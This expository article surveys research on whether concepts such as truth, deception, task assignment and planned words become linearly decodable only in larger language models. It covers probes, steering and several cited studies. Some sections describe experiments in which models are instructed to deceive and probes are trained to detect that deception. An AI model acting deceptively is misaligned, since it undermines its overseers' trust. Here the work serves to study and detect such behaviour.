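# Concepts that become linearly decodable only above a certain model size

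## What it means for a concept to have a direction, and to gain one with size

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers often release several sizes of a model together, trained by similar methods, as a *model family*. They measure size by the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training, so a 7B model has seven billion of them. While a model processes a text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, and a weighted sum of those numbers is often enough to tell whether a review is favourable, a request is harmful or a statement is true. In some studies, the weighted sum works on a large model but fails on a smaller one from the same family. The larger model may have a concept that the smaller one lacks, but there are at least three other possible explanations, and the choice between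 them depends largely on what the researchers measured.

### Activations, layers and width

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers; Llama-3.1-8B has 32 and Gemma-3-12B has 48. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the information at each token separately. Each step computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the old one. The running total at each token is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original list and the outputs of all the layers so far.

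An *activation* is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. The length of this list is the model's *width*, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Qwen2.5-7B has a width of 3,584. Larger models in a family usually have more layers as well as greater width, so models of different sizes differ in several ways at once.

An activation with 3,584 coordinates is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The individual coordinates therefore have no special status, and there is no reason to expect a concept to occupy a single one. A concept may instead have a *concept direction*, a vector along which the activation shifts when the concept is present.

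### Reading a direction with a probe

A *linear probe* is a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a label from the total. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method on image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they measure the network without changing it. The weights form a vector, so every linear probe gives a candidate direction for the concept it predicts.

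Papers in this literature often choose the weights in one of two ways. *Logistic regression* turns the total into a probability and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labelled examples as well as possible. The *difference-in-means direction* is the average activation of one class minus the average activation of the other, so it needs no such fitting. Marks and Tegmark (2023) call the probe built on this direction a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth*.

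Logistic regression and difference-in-means can give different directions, even in a model with a width of two. Suppose three true statements have activations (0, −2), (2, 0) and (4, 2), and three false ones have (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 2 for every true statement and 0 for every false one, so a straight line separates the classes, and logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1). The class averages are (2, 0) and (0, 0), so the difference-in-means direction is (2, 0), which ignores the second coordinate. The classes overlap along that direction, because the first coordinates are 0, 2 and 4 for the true statements and −2, 0 and 2 for the false ones.

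The usual measure of such overlap is *AUROC*, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Of the nine true–false pairs in the example, the difference-in-means direction ranks six correctly, ties on two and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 7/9, or 0.78. Logistic regression scores 1. *Probe error* is 1 minus AUROC, which is 0.22 for difference-in-means and 0 for logistic regression.

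The order reverses when the directions are used to move activations. Adding (2, 0) to the three false points puts them exactly on the three true ones. Adding (1, −1) also raises their scores to 2, so the probe classes them as true, but their average is then (1, −1), while the average of the true statements is (2, 0). The logistic regression direction is tilted to cancel variation unrelated to truth. The tilt improves classification but makes the direction a worse description of how true and false statements differ.

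A second set of four points has (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the other. Both classes average to (0, 0), and any weighted sum of the coordinates gives them the same average score, so no line can separate them, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A curve can separate them, because the product of the two coordinates is 1 in the first class and −1 in the second. One such curve is the hyperbola on which the product equals one half. Whether a line can separate the points also depends on how they are labeled. If the same four points are labeled by whether the first coordinate is positive, a vertical line separates them perfectly.

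Low AUROC from a linear probe does not show that the information is missing. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information as the photograph, but a person could not recognize the lion from it in time to escape. Researchers could use a more flexible probe that draws curved boundaries, but it may learn to compute something that the network never computes, a risk described in Yonatan Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021). A concept is *linearly decodable* when a linear probe can predict it on examples outside the training set, which requires the information to be both present and in a form that a linear probe can use.

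Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that language models should favour linear representations because parts of the network take their input from the residual stream through linear maps. These parts include the last step, which turns activations into scores for the next token. They conclude that any feature that passes through such a map must lie along directions that stay the same across contexts. To test this, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear last step with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In some training runs, the network still arranged the numbers in a tidier, circular pattern, and in those runs the linear probe worked. The argument covers features that a linear step uses, which may not include every concept a researcher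 might label.

### Three tests that are easy to confuse

Papers use "the model represents X" for findings of quite different strength. In the *held-out test*, researchers train a probe on part of a dataset and score it on the rest. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They presented each of 306 true facts as the assistant's reply, once under an instruction describing the assistant as honest and once under one describing it as deceptive. They cut the last five words of each reply, so that it could still end either way, and trained probes on the remaining words, which are identical in the two versions. On the 20% of facts held out for testing, three of their five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000.

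Such a result shows that the activations carry a linear signal that correlates with the label in this dataset. The signal could be any effect of having the word "deceptive" in an instruction. Even an untrained network can produce a readable signal. Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. A common safeguard is to train a second probe on shuffled labels and measure how much better the real one performs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, recommends this along with checking that results hold across random seeds and data splits.

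The *transfer test* applies the trained probe to a dataset with a different topic or sentence structure. The best deception probe scored 0.992 on a dataset where, as in training, honest and deceptive cases differed only in the instruction. The best score was 0.706 on 371 role-play scenarios, where a character has a reason to lie and the answers themselves differ. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, made a more targeted change to the input. They probed a robot-control model for how much of a task remained, and the probe accounted for 95% of the variation on ordinary episodes. Then they swapped the object named in the instruction, a pear for an apple, and left the camera images unchanged. The probe's output hardly changed even though the robot was no longer advancing the task it had been given, most likely because the probe relied on the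 images and not on the instruction.

In the *intervention test*, researchers add a vector along the direction to the model's activations, which is called *steering*, and observe whether its behaviour changes. Bhardwaj and colleagues steered the robot model forward by a fifth of a task's progress, but its actions did not shift towards those of a later stage. At the strongest setting, Bajwa and Poesio's deception vector moved the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether a role-play transcript was deceptive by about a third of the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. They also had a second model rate the steered model's written replies for deception on a ten-point scale. Steering changed the average rating by at most 1.3 points, so changing how a model classifies deception is evidently different from making it deceive.

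How accurately a direction classifies examples is a poor guide to how well it steers the model. Marks and Tegmark score an intervention by how much of the gap between false and true statements it closes in the model's answers. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with training data about cities, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction 0.77, although the two probes were about equally accurate on the statements in question. The two-dimensional example above suggests why. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two types on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer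 to the difference-in-means end than the best direction for probing.

Other work traces the problem to what the probe relies on. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to the directions that most affect later computation, which improves steering substantially and lowers median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into features and reports that deleting those that matter to both the probe and the model flips the model's output far more often than deleting those that matter only to the probe. However, a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one because the model may carry the same information elsewhere.

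### What counts as an onset

A *representational onset* is a model size below which a concept fails a stated test of linear decodability and above which it passes. A complete definition specifies the test, the number of labelled examples and the pass mark, because changing any of these can move the onset or remove it.

The size at which a concept appears to become decodable depends partly on the test. With a pass mark of 0.90, deception in the 8B model passes easily on held-out facts. It scores only 0.706 on the role-play scenarios, which test transfer, while researchers at Apollo Research had reached 0.964 with Llama-3.3-70B using the same style of training data. The transfer test therefore places the onset somewhere between 8B and 70B, although the 8B model is already past it on the held-out test. Bajwa and Poesio call size a plausible explanation for the difference between the models,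 but the results also come from different model releases and research teams, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

The number of labels can matter just as much. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on seven Qwen2.5 models to detect whether short factual statements were true, using between 32 and a million labels. The probe on the 0.5B model needs 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best possible score, and the probe on the 72B model needs 240. With a million labels, the two probes score 0.82 and 0.94. With 1,000, the fitted curves put them at about 0.54 and 0.86. If the pass mark is 0.80, a researcher with 1,000 labels would conclude that truth becomes decodable somewhere between 0.5B and 72B, while a researcher with a million would find it decodable even in the smallest model.

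An onset also doesn't show whether the change was gradual or sudden. Suppose one concept has AUROCs of 0.70, 0.76, 0.82 and 0.88 at 1B, 3B, 10B and 30B, and another has 0.51, 0.52, 0.93 and 0.94. With a pass mark of 0.80, both have an onset between 3B and 10B, but the first climbs steadily and only the second jumps. The same issue arose over abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. According to Barez and colleagues, some of them turned out to improve smoothly once researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, but others stayed abrupt. Distinguishing a steady climb from a jump requires several sizes on either side of the change, and model families often have too few. Marks and Tegmark had three (7B, 13B and 70B).

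### Four readings of the same finding

Suppose a probe passes on a large model and fails on a small one. Four readings are on offer:

- The larger model has formed an abstraction, such as truth in general, where the smaller one has only narrower or more superficial features.
- Both models carry the concept, and it becomes steadily easier to read as size grows, so the onset marks only where a smooth curve crosses the pass mark.
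- The small model had a linear representation all along, but the researchers asked the probe for the wrong label, as in the four-point example.
- What the models saw in training, and how their developers trained them, matters more than how many parameters they have.

These readings can be true together, and different ones may fit different concepts, but they make different predictions. If readability rises smoothly, more labels should shrink the gap. If the old label was wrong, a new one should close it. If training is what matters, models of equal size should differ.

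The answer matters in practice because researchers often develop probes and steering methods on small models, which take less compute to run, and hope the same methods will work on large ones. Bajwa and Poesio worked only on an 8B model, with a single graphics processor, and left 70B for later. Researchers cannot directly reuse the vectors, since models of different width have activations of different length, and Wu and Wei note that each new model needs its own probe. If larger models form new abstractions, a method's failure on a small model is weak evidence about a large one, and its success may depend on a surface feature that the large model handles differently. If readability rises smoothly with size, researchers can use small models to predict results on large ones. If the label was wrong, they need a better label, not a bigger model. If training matters more than size, a small model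 with similar training may be a better stand-in than a larger one without it. Even on a single model, probes can have trouble with new data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini struggle with long inputs and conversations of many turns.

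## The case that larger models form abstractions that smaller ones lack

A probe can fail on a small model because the model does not represent the concept. On this view, a small model computes only narrow features, such as which words a statement contains or how strongly a city and a country are associated. A probe trained on one kind of statement learns whichever of these features matches the labels, then fails on another kind, where that feature no longer matches them. A larger model also computes a feature shared by true statements of every kind, which a probe can find.

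The view comes from Marks and Tegmark, whose study of how language models represent truth is still the main evidence for it. In the first version, from 2023, they tested only LLaMA-13B. In a later revision, they compared three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 (7B, 13B and 70B) and concluded that models represent truth linearly once they are large enough.

### Statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements whose truth or falsehood nobody would dispute and LLaMA-13B was likely to have learned. Their cities dataset has 1,496 statements, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", with one true and one false for each city. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, because otherwise a probe might have scored well just by learning that statements ending in "China" are usually true. A second dataset has 354 translations of Spanish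 words, and Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed the ambiguous ones by hand. For the number comparisons, they took the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten and put every ordered pair into two templates, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", which gives 1,980 statements per template.

The argument depends mostly on datasets of opposite statements. Adding "not" to a statement about a city flips its label but leaves the other words unchanged, as does replacing "larger" with "smaller" in a statement comparing numbers. A feature tied to the unchanged words will therefore match truth in one dataset and contradict it in the other. The study also uses conjunctions and disjunctions of city statements, three messier collections from earlier papers, and 10,000 passages of nonfactual text. Each passage ends in either LLaMA-13B's most probable next token or its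 hundredth most probable, so a probe trained on them learns plausibility rather than truth.

All the probes use the activation at the full stop that ends the statement. *Activation patching* partly supports this choice. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy the activation at a single layer and token from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. In the 7B and 13B models, information about the whole statement gathers at the closing punctuation. In the 70B model, this happens for statements about cities but not for translations, so a probe at the full stop does not measure quite the same thing at every size.

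### Three sizes, three pictures

The clearest sign of a change with model size is a set of plots by Marks and Tegmark. They used principal component analysis, which ignores labels, to find the top two directions along which the activations for both kinds of number comparison vary most, and plotted the activations along those directions.

In the 7B model, the representations of statements comparing two numbers cluster by surface features, such as whether the statement contains the word "eighty". These clusters don't separate true statements from false ones, because every pair of numbers appears in both orders and so exactly half of the statements containing "eighty" are true. In the 13B model, true and false statements separate, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, so true "larger than" statements lie on the same side as false "smaller than" ones. In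 the 70B model, true statements of both kinds lie on one side and false ones on the other.

A similar sequence appears within a single model, from layer to layer. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the one for their negations. A few layers later the two directions are at right angles, and eventually they line up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers compute something like "close association". Paris and France are closely associated, which makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. Later layers would then compute a more abstract feature that fits both. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found the same progression in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes for plain city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones,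 meaning that they almost always scored false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

The plots could miss a truth direction in the 7B model, because principal component analysis shows only the largest sources of variation and the model's activations might vary less along that direction. Testing for such a direction requires a probe that uses the labels.

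### Two features behind one label

Marks and Tegmark explain the pictures with two features: one that tracks truth in both datasets, and one that tracks truth in one dataset and falsehood in the other. For number comparisons, a natural candidate for the second feature is whether the first number is larger than the second, since that makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false.

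A small calculation shows how much this explains. Let the first coordinate of an activation carry the truth feature, with strength *a*, and the second carry the reversing feature, with strength *b*. True "larger than" statements then sit at (*a*, *b*) and false ones at (−*a*, −*b*). True "smaller than" statements sit at (*a*, −*b*) and false ones at (−*a*, *b*). The two difference-in-means directions are (2*a*, 2*b*) and (2*a*, −2*b*), and the cosine of the angle between them is

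(*a*² − *b*²) / (*a*² + *b*²).

If the reversing feature is much stronger than the truth feature, the cosine is close to −1 and the directions are nearly opposite, as in the 13B plot. If the truth feature is much stronger, the cosine is close to 1, as in the 70B plot. If the two are equally strong, the directions are at right angles, as for cities and their negations partway through the 13B model. In the 7B plot, neither feature is strong enough to stand out from the wording.

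The same calculation shows why a failure to transfer is ambiguous. A probe that uses the "larger than" direction gives a true "smaller than" statement a score of 2(*a*² − *b*²), so it gets every "smaller than" statement wrong while *a* is less than *b* and every one right once *a* exceeds *b*. If *a* grew gradually with model size, transfer accuracy would jump from 0% to 100% at the crossing point, even though the smaller models already had the truth feature.

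Training on both kinds of statement together is a fairer test. The reversing feature cancels out of the averages, which leaves the direction (2*a*, 0), and the probe works on both kinds however weak the truth feature is, as long as there is little noise. The probe fails when *a* is zero, because the model then has only the reversing feature, and truth depends on that feature combined with the kind of comparison. No line can separate true statements from false ones in that case, as with the four points in the previous section. To show that a small model lacks the abstraction, one would want to see its probes fail even after this training.

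In the 2023 version, Marks and Tegmark considered two rival explanations. The model may have no truth direction, only features such as number size and word associations that sometimes correlate with truth. Or it may have several truth directions, such as one for negated statements and another for comparisons. Either would explain why each dataset separates on its own and why the directions differ between datasets. Marks and Tegmark try to rule out the first by arguing that it would require a feature other than truth that matches truth across all their datasets and also affects how the model judges statements. The second is harder to dismiss, and later work has found limits to how well a single truth direction generalizes, even in large models.

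### Transfer by size

In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with every probing method Marks and Tegmark used. Average transfer across all the test sets was worse in the 7B model. Marks and Tegmark take this as evidence that the larger models represent a more general concept. A larger model is bound to be better at judging statements, but that doesn't imply that a probe trained on numbers will work better on Spanish vocabulary.

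*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested whether wording alone could produce such results by training classifiers on the letters and words of the same statements, without any language model. The classifiers reached 97% to 99% accuracy on the number comparisons, since a sentence that starts "ninety-eight is larger than" is almost always true. High probe accuracy within those datasets is therefore very weak evidence of abstraction, and transfer between datasets is much better evidence. When trained on the number comparisons and tested on translations, the wording classifier got 49%, while the published mass-mean probes got 97% at both 13B and 70B.

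Plausibility does not explain the results either. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text do well on translations, where truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95, but they do worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

The 13B and 70B models have similar scores whenever the probes' training data includes opposites. Probes trained on city statements and their negations scored 96% on negated translation statements at 13B and 99% at 70B. The abstraction already seems to be present at 13B in these tests, so almost all the evidence that a smaller model lacks it comes from LLaMA-2-7B. Some of the 7B model's failures may reflect ignorance of the facts being tested, because the original datasets contain facts that a 13B model was likely to know. With three sizes from one family, it's also hard to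 tell a general effect of size from a peculiarity of the smallest model.

The results are less clear when the training data contains only one kind of statement. In the published mass-mean scores that Garg lists, probes trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" are 7% accurate at 13B and 55% at 70B. The 7% fits the opposite directions in the plot very well, but 55% is barely above guessing, which is a poor result for a model that supposedly puts both kinds on one axis. From cities to negated cities, accuracy falls from 75% at 13B to 37% at 70B. In terms of the two features, the reversing one would be stronger in the larger model here, at least at the layer and token tested. Increasing model size does not reliably make the narrow features less prominent.

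The best probing method also changes with size. Mass-mean probes do worse than logistic regression at 7B and roughly match it at 13B and 70B. At 7B they also do worse than Contrast-Consistent Search, which uses no truth labels and looks for a direction along which statements and their opposites lie far apart. One likely reason is that mass-mean probes, unlike the other two methods, can't adjust their direction to avoid interfering features, which matters more if surface features account for most of the variation. A researcher who used only mass-mean probes would see a bigger gap between 7B and 13B than one who used logistic regression.

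### Changing the model's verdict

To see whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark gave each model two translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. They measured the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Let *T* be the average of this difference over true statements and *F* the average over false ones. Next, they added the probe's direction to the activations for the false statements, scaled so that the probe itself would score the average false statement like the average true one. If the new average is *F*′, the intervention score from the previous section, called the *normalized indirect effect*, is

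(*F*′ − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

Suppose *F* is −0.4 and *T* is 0.6. An intervention that raises the value for false statements to 0.1 closes half of the gap and scores 0.5. For the reverse test, the researchers subtracted the direction from true statements and measured how far the answers fell towards those for false ones. Scores slightly above 1 mean that the intervention overshot.

These are some of the results, all measured on translations:

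| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
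| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The rows for both kinds of number comparison favour the abstraction view. At 13B, the logistic regression direction hardly affects how the model judges a translation. At 70B, it closes about half of the gap in one direction and all of it in the other. Statements about numbers and statements about Spanish vocabulary have little in common besides being true or false, so this transfer is what a shared concept of truth should produce.

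Other rows fit less well. With mass-mean probes at 13B, "larger than" alone scores 0.71, and adding "smaller than" lowers the score to 0.26. If the opposites cancel a reversing feature, the combined data should give the better direction, and it does give the more accurate probe. Marks and Tegmark call the lower score surprising and leave it unexplained. For cities, the effect on false statements rises from 13B to 70B with logistic regression but falls with mass-mean probes.

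The direction derived from likely and unlikely text makes the models treat false statements as true about as well as the truth directions do. But truth and probability nearly coincide on the translations used, so the test can hardly separate them. The likelihood direction falls well short only in the reverse test at 70B, where it scores 0.27 against 0.89 or more for the truth directions. The paper reports no 7B results for this experiment, so there is no causal result for the one model whose probes transferred poorly.

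Another limit is that all the statements are simple and uncontroversial, so the true ones are also commonly believed and easy to verify. The larger models may have formed a general concept that is close to truth but distinct from it, such as whether a statement is commonly believed.

### More capable models and negated facts

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, studied negation in eight models: Llama-2 at 7B and 13B and Llama-3.1 at 8B and 70B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on negations of the same statements. Because both sets involve the same facts, a model's ignorance of those facts cannot alone explain why a probe works on one set and fails on the other.

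The probes failed on all six topics in the two Llama-2-7B models. They worked on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-trained version. Bao and colleagues used four kinds of probe, one of them nonlinear, and the differences between them were negligible from the 13B chat model onwards. They conclude that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models rather than the probing methods. They also trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, where AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the truth direction must come from training.

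However, the threshold for success was very low. A probe "worked" on a topic if its AUROC was above 0.5, so 0.55 would count the same as a perfect score. A failure could mean either that the probe found nothing or that it ranked the statements backwards. A backwards ranking would suggest a strong reversing feature rather than the absence of a truth feature.

The choice of layer is also a problem. Bao and colleagues probed each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements differed most relative to the spread within each class. For Llama-2-7B this was layer 12, although only the translation topic showed a clear peak there. Poulis and colleagues report that in the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the general truth feature catches up with the one that reverses under negation at about layer 12. If Llama-2-7B makes the same change a few layers later, a probe at layer 12 would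 miss it.

The models' ranking reflects capability, which depends only partly on size. Llama-3.1-8B does as well as the older 13B model and much better than the older 7B one, which is nearly the same size. An extra billion parameters could hardly explain the increase from no topics to four, so the cause is probably something in how Meta trained the newer generation. The study is good evidence that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, but weaker evidence about how many parameters a model needs to develop one.

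Bao and colleagues found that truth probes trained on single facts in Llama-3.1-8B transferred to conjunctions, multiple-choice exams and trivia questions. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, these probes generally beat probes trained on MMLU itself. They also used a probe to screen the model's answers to trivia questions. It accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% of all answers. They did not run these tests on the smaller or larger models, so the results don't show the model size at which truth directions become this general.

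### Deceptive arguments

The contrast between sizes is sharper for deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) studied four Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 14B and two DeepSeek reasoning models, at 1.5B and 7B. They reduced MMLU questions to two options and told each model to write a persuasive argument for one of them. An argument for the wrong option counted as deceptive. They then used a logistic regression probe on the final token's activation to distinguish deceptive arguments from non-deceptive ones.

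At 1.5B parameters, the probes performed at chance. From 7B up, they reached 70% to 80% accuracy, and on the 7B reasoning model they exceeded 90%. Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

In this study each model wrote its own arguments, whereas the truth studies used the same text for every model. The small models were worse at following the instruction to deceive. By the researchers' classification, 66.5% of responses from the 1.5B Qwen model were deceptive, against 79.2% at 14B. This lowers the score a perfect probe could get. If those percentages apply to the arguments for wrong options, and every argument for a right option is honest, a perfect probe would agree with the labels 83% of the time at 1.5B and 90% at 14B. Faulty labels therefore explain part of the gap but not a score of 50%. Boxo and colleagues also filtered out arguments that strayed from the instructions,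 which should have helped the small models.

Ignorance could explain more of the gap between small and large models. A model that doesn't know which option is right will write the same kind of argument for both, so the label "deceptive" is based on the answer key and not on anything the model computed. The chance-level result at 1.5B may only show that the model lacks the facts, which leaves open whether it has a concept of deception. A fair comparison would use only questions that every model can answer.

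Boxo and colleagues also counted deception directions. They trained a probe, removed its direction from all the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for the 3B Qwen model and nearly 100 for the 14B one. Larger models therefore seem to spread information about deception over many directions rather than gather it into a single abstraction. Larger models are also wider, which leaves more directions to find, but width doesn't fully explain the counts, since the 7B reasoning model also took nearly 100 rounds.

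### Keeping track of who has which task

The best comparison for a concept that does not depend on stored facts comes from Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. They gave each model a list of six pairs, each assigning a one-word task to a name, then some distracting text, then a request for the task belonging to one of the names. They reshuffled the names and tasks for every trial, so no name predicts any task, and a wording classifier like the one that solved the number comparisons would fail. The probe had to recover the right task from the activation at the end of the request.

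The models came from Pythia, a family whose developers trained every size on the same data in the same order. At the end of training, a probe at a fixed middle layer scored near or below chance (one in six, from guessing at random among the listed tasks) on the 160M and 410M models. It scored between 0.65 and 0.71 on the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models.

Of all these results, this one looks most like a jump. Accuracy rises steeply between 410M and 1B, then stays flat while the model grows almost sevenfold, whereas Wu and Wei found that error declined steadily for safety probes. During training, accuracy rose clearly in the three larger models but showed no reliable trend in the two smaller ones, which suggests that the smaller models were not just learning more slowly. Choosing a different layer did not help the 410M model either, since its probe stayed between 0.06 and 0.15 in a separate experiment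 that picked the best layer on validation data.

The scores depend on the method. In a second implementation with a different choice of layer, the 1.4B model reached 0.97, so the plateau at about 0.7 may be specific to the middle layer. If so, the plateau above 1B would be weak evidence on whether the larger models differ.

The information can also affect the model's answers. When the probe's answer differed from that of the fully trained 1.4B model, Ravulapalli and Chadha steered the model towards the probe's answer, and its accuracy rose from 32% to 75%. The same procedure raised the 6.9B model's accuracy from 32% to 60%.

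Results from a second family, OLMo-2, are inconclusive. Its 1B model ended at 2.3 times the baseline and its 13B model at 1.6 times, the opposite of what a size effect would produce, and the 7B run stopped early in training. The researchers did not release the code that produced those probes, so nobody can check how they chose the layers. Tracking which name goes with which task is also less demanding than representing truth. The Pythia result shows that a small model can lack a linearly decodable representation that larger models trained on the same text have, but it concerns models far smaller than LLaMA-2-7B.

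### Words chosen in advance

Work on planning comes closest to showing that larger models use a new kind of feature. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", but to write "an" the model must already have chosen a word that starts with a vowel. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Performance improved gradually through 4B and 8B, and only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

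The researchers then looked for the planned word inside the models using *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that approximate a model's feed-forward steps with a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, and each ideally represents one concept. In the 14B model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the article and raised the probability of "an". Turning such features off made the model worse at choosing "an", while multiplying their activations by five improved its performance on cases it had got wrong.

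A lack of knowledge explains the smaller models' failures less well here than in the deception study. In a companion task about counting the remaining dogs, models below 14B could work out that one was left but did not use that result in time to choose the verb, and still wrote "there are 1 dog". The smallest models seldom had any planning features active, while the 4B and 8B models had many when they succeeded and far fewer when they failed. Boosting the features helped those models too. Hanna and Ameisen call these mechanisms nascent, which fits a gradual build-up at least as well as a concept that appears at one size.

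A rhyming word can be decodable well before a model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models from three families write the second line of a rhyming couplet, and trained linear probes to predict its final word from the activation at the line break, before the second line began. They measured how much better this worked than probing one token later. In Gemma-3, the advantage grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8B and clearly positive only in the largest models, at 32B and 70B.

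Judged by the probe alone, all three model families come to represent the rhyme in advance as they grow. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of its completions, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Both kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even though a probe could decode the rhyme at the line break. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B, the only model that used the representation at the line break.

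## The case that readability rises smoothly with size

A small model may represent a concept and still be hard to probe, because the signal is faint or mixed with other features. If that problem shrinks steadily as models grow, probe accuracy at intermediate sizes should fall on a smooth curve, and training the probe on more labels should make the concept decodable in smaller models.

### Maps and dates

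Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found an early sign of a gradual trend. They ran tens of thousands of names and headlines through the three LLaMA-2 models and trained linear probes to predict where each place is, or when a person died, a song came out or a headline ran. For places around the world, the predictions accounted for 88.1% of the variation in the true coordinates at 7B, 89.6% at 13B and 91.1% at 70B. For *New York Times* headlines, they accounted for 56.4%, 64.5% and 74.6% of the variation in dates. Results on all six datasets improved with each increase in model size.

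Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones at any size, so the 7B model probably did not encode the missing information nonlinearly. Accuracy also rose with size among Pythia models from 160M to 6.9B, but they scored far below LLaMA-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on much less data. They tested only three LLaMA-2 sizes, which is enough to show that probe accuracy improves with size but too few to show the shape of the curve.

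### Pairs that differ only where it counts

Wu and Wei measured how readability changes with model size. They probed 20 base models, which are not trained as assistants: seven sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B, four each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, three of Ministral-3 and two of OLMo-3. For each model, they trained probes on ten dataset sizes, from 32 to a million labels, and scored them on 36,000 separate examples.

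Publicly available safety datasets were too easy to show the effect of model size. On 14 of them, a classifier using only words and pairs of neighbouring words had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 on half of these datasets with only 32 labels. If harmful requests are full of words like "steal", a probe on a 7B model scores so well that one on a 72B model has almost no room to do better, and size appears not to matter. The datasets also had too few labels, at most 31,623 each.

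Wu and Wei therefore built *minimal pairs*, in which two examples differ only in the text that decides the label. In one pair, Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) or the United States Marine Corps (false). Each wrong answer is the right answer for somebody else, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the label.

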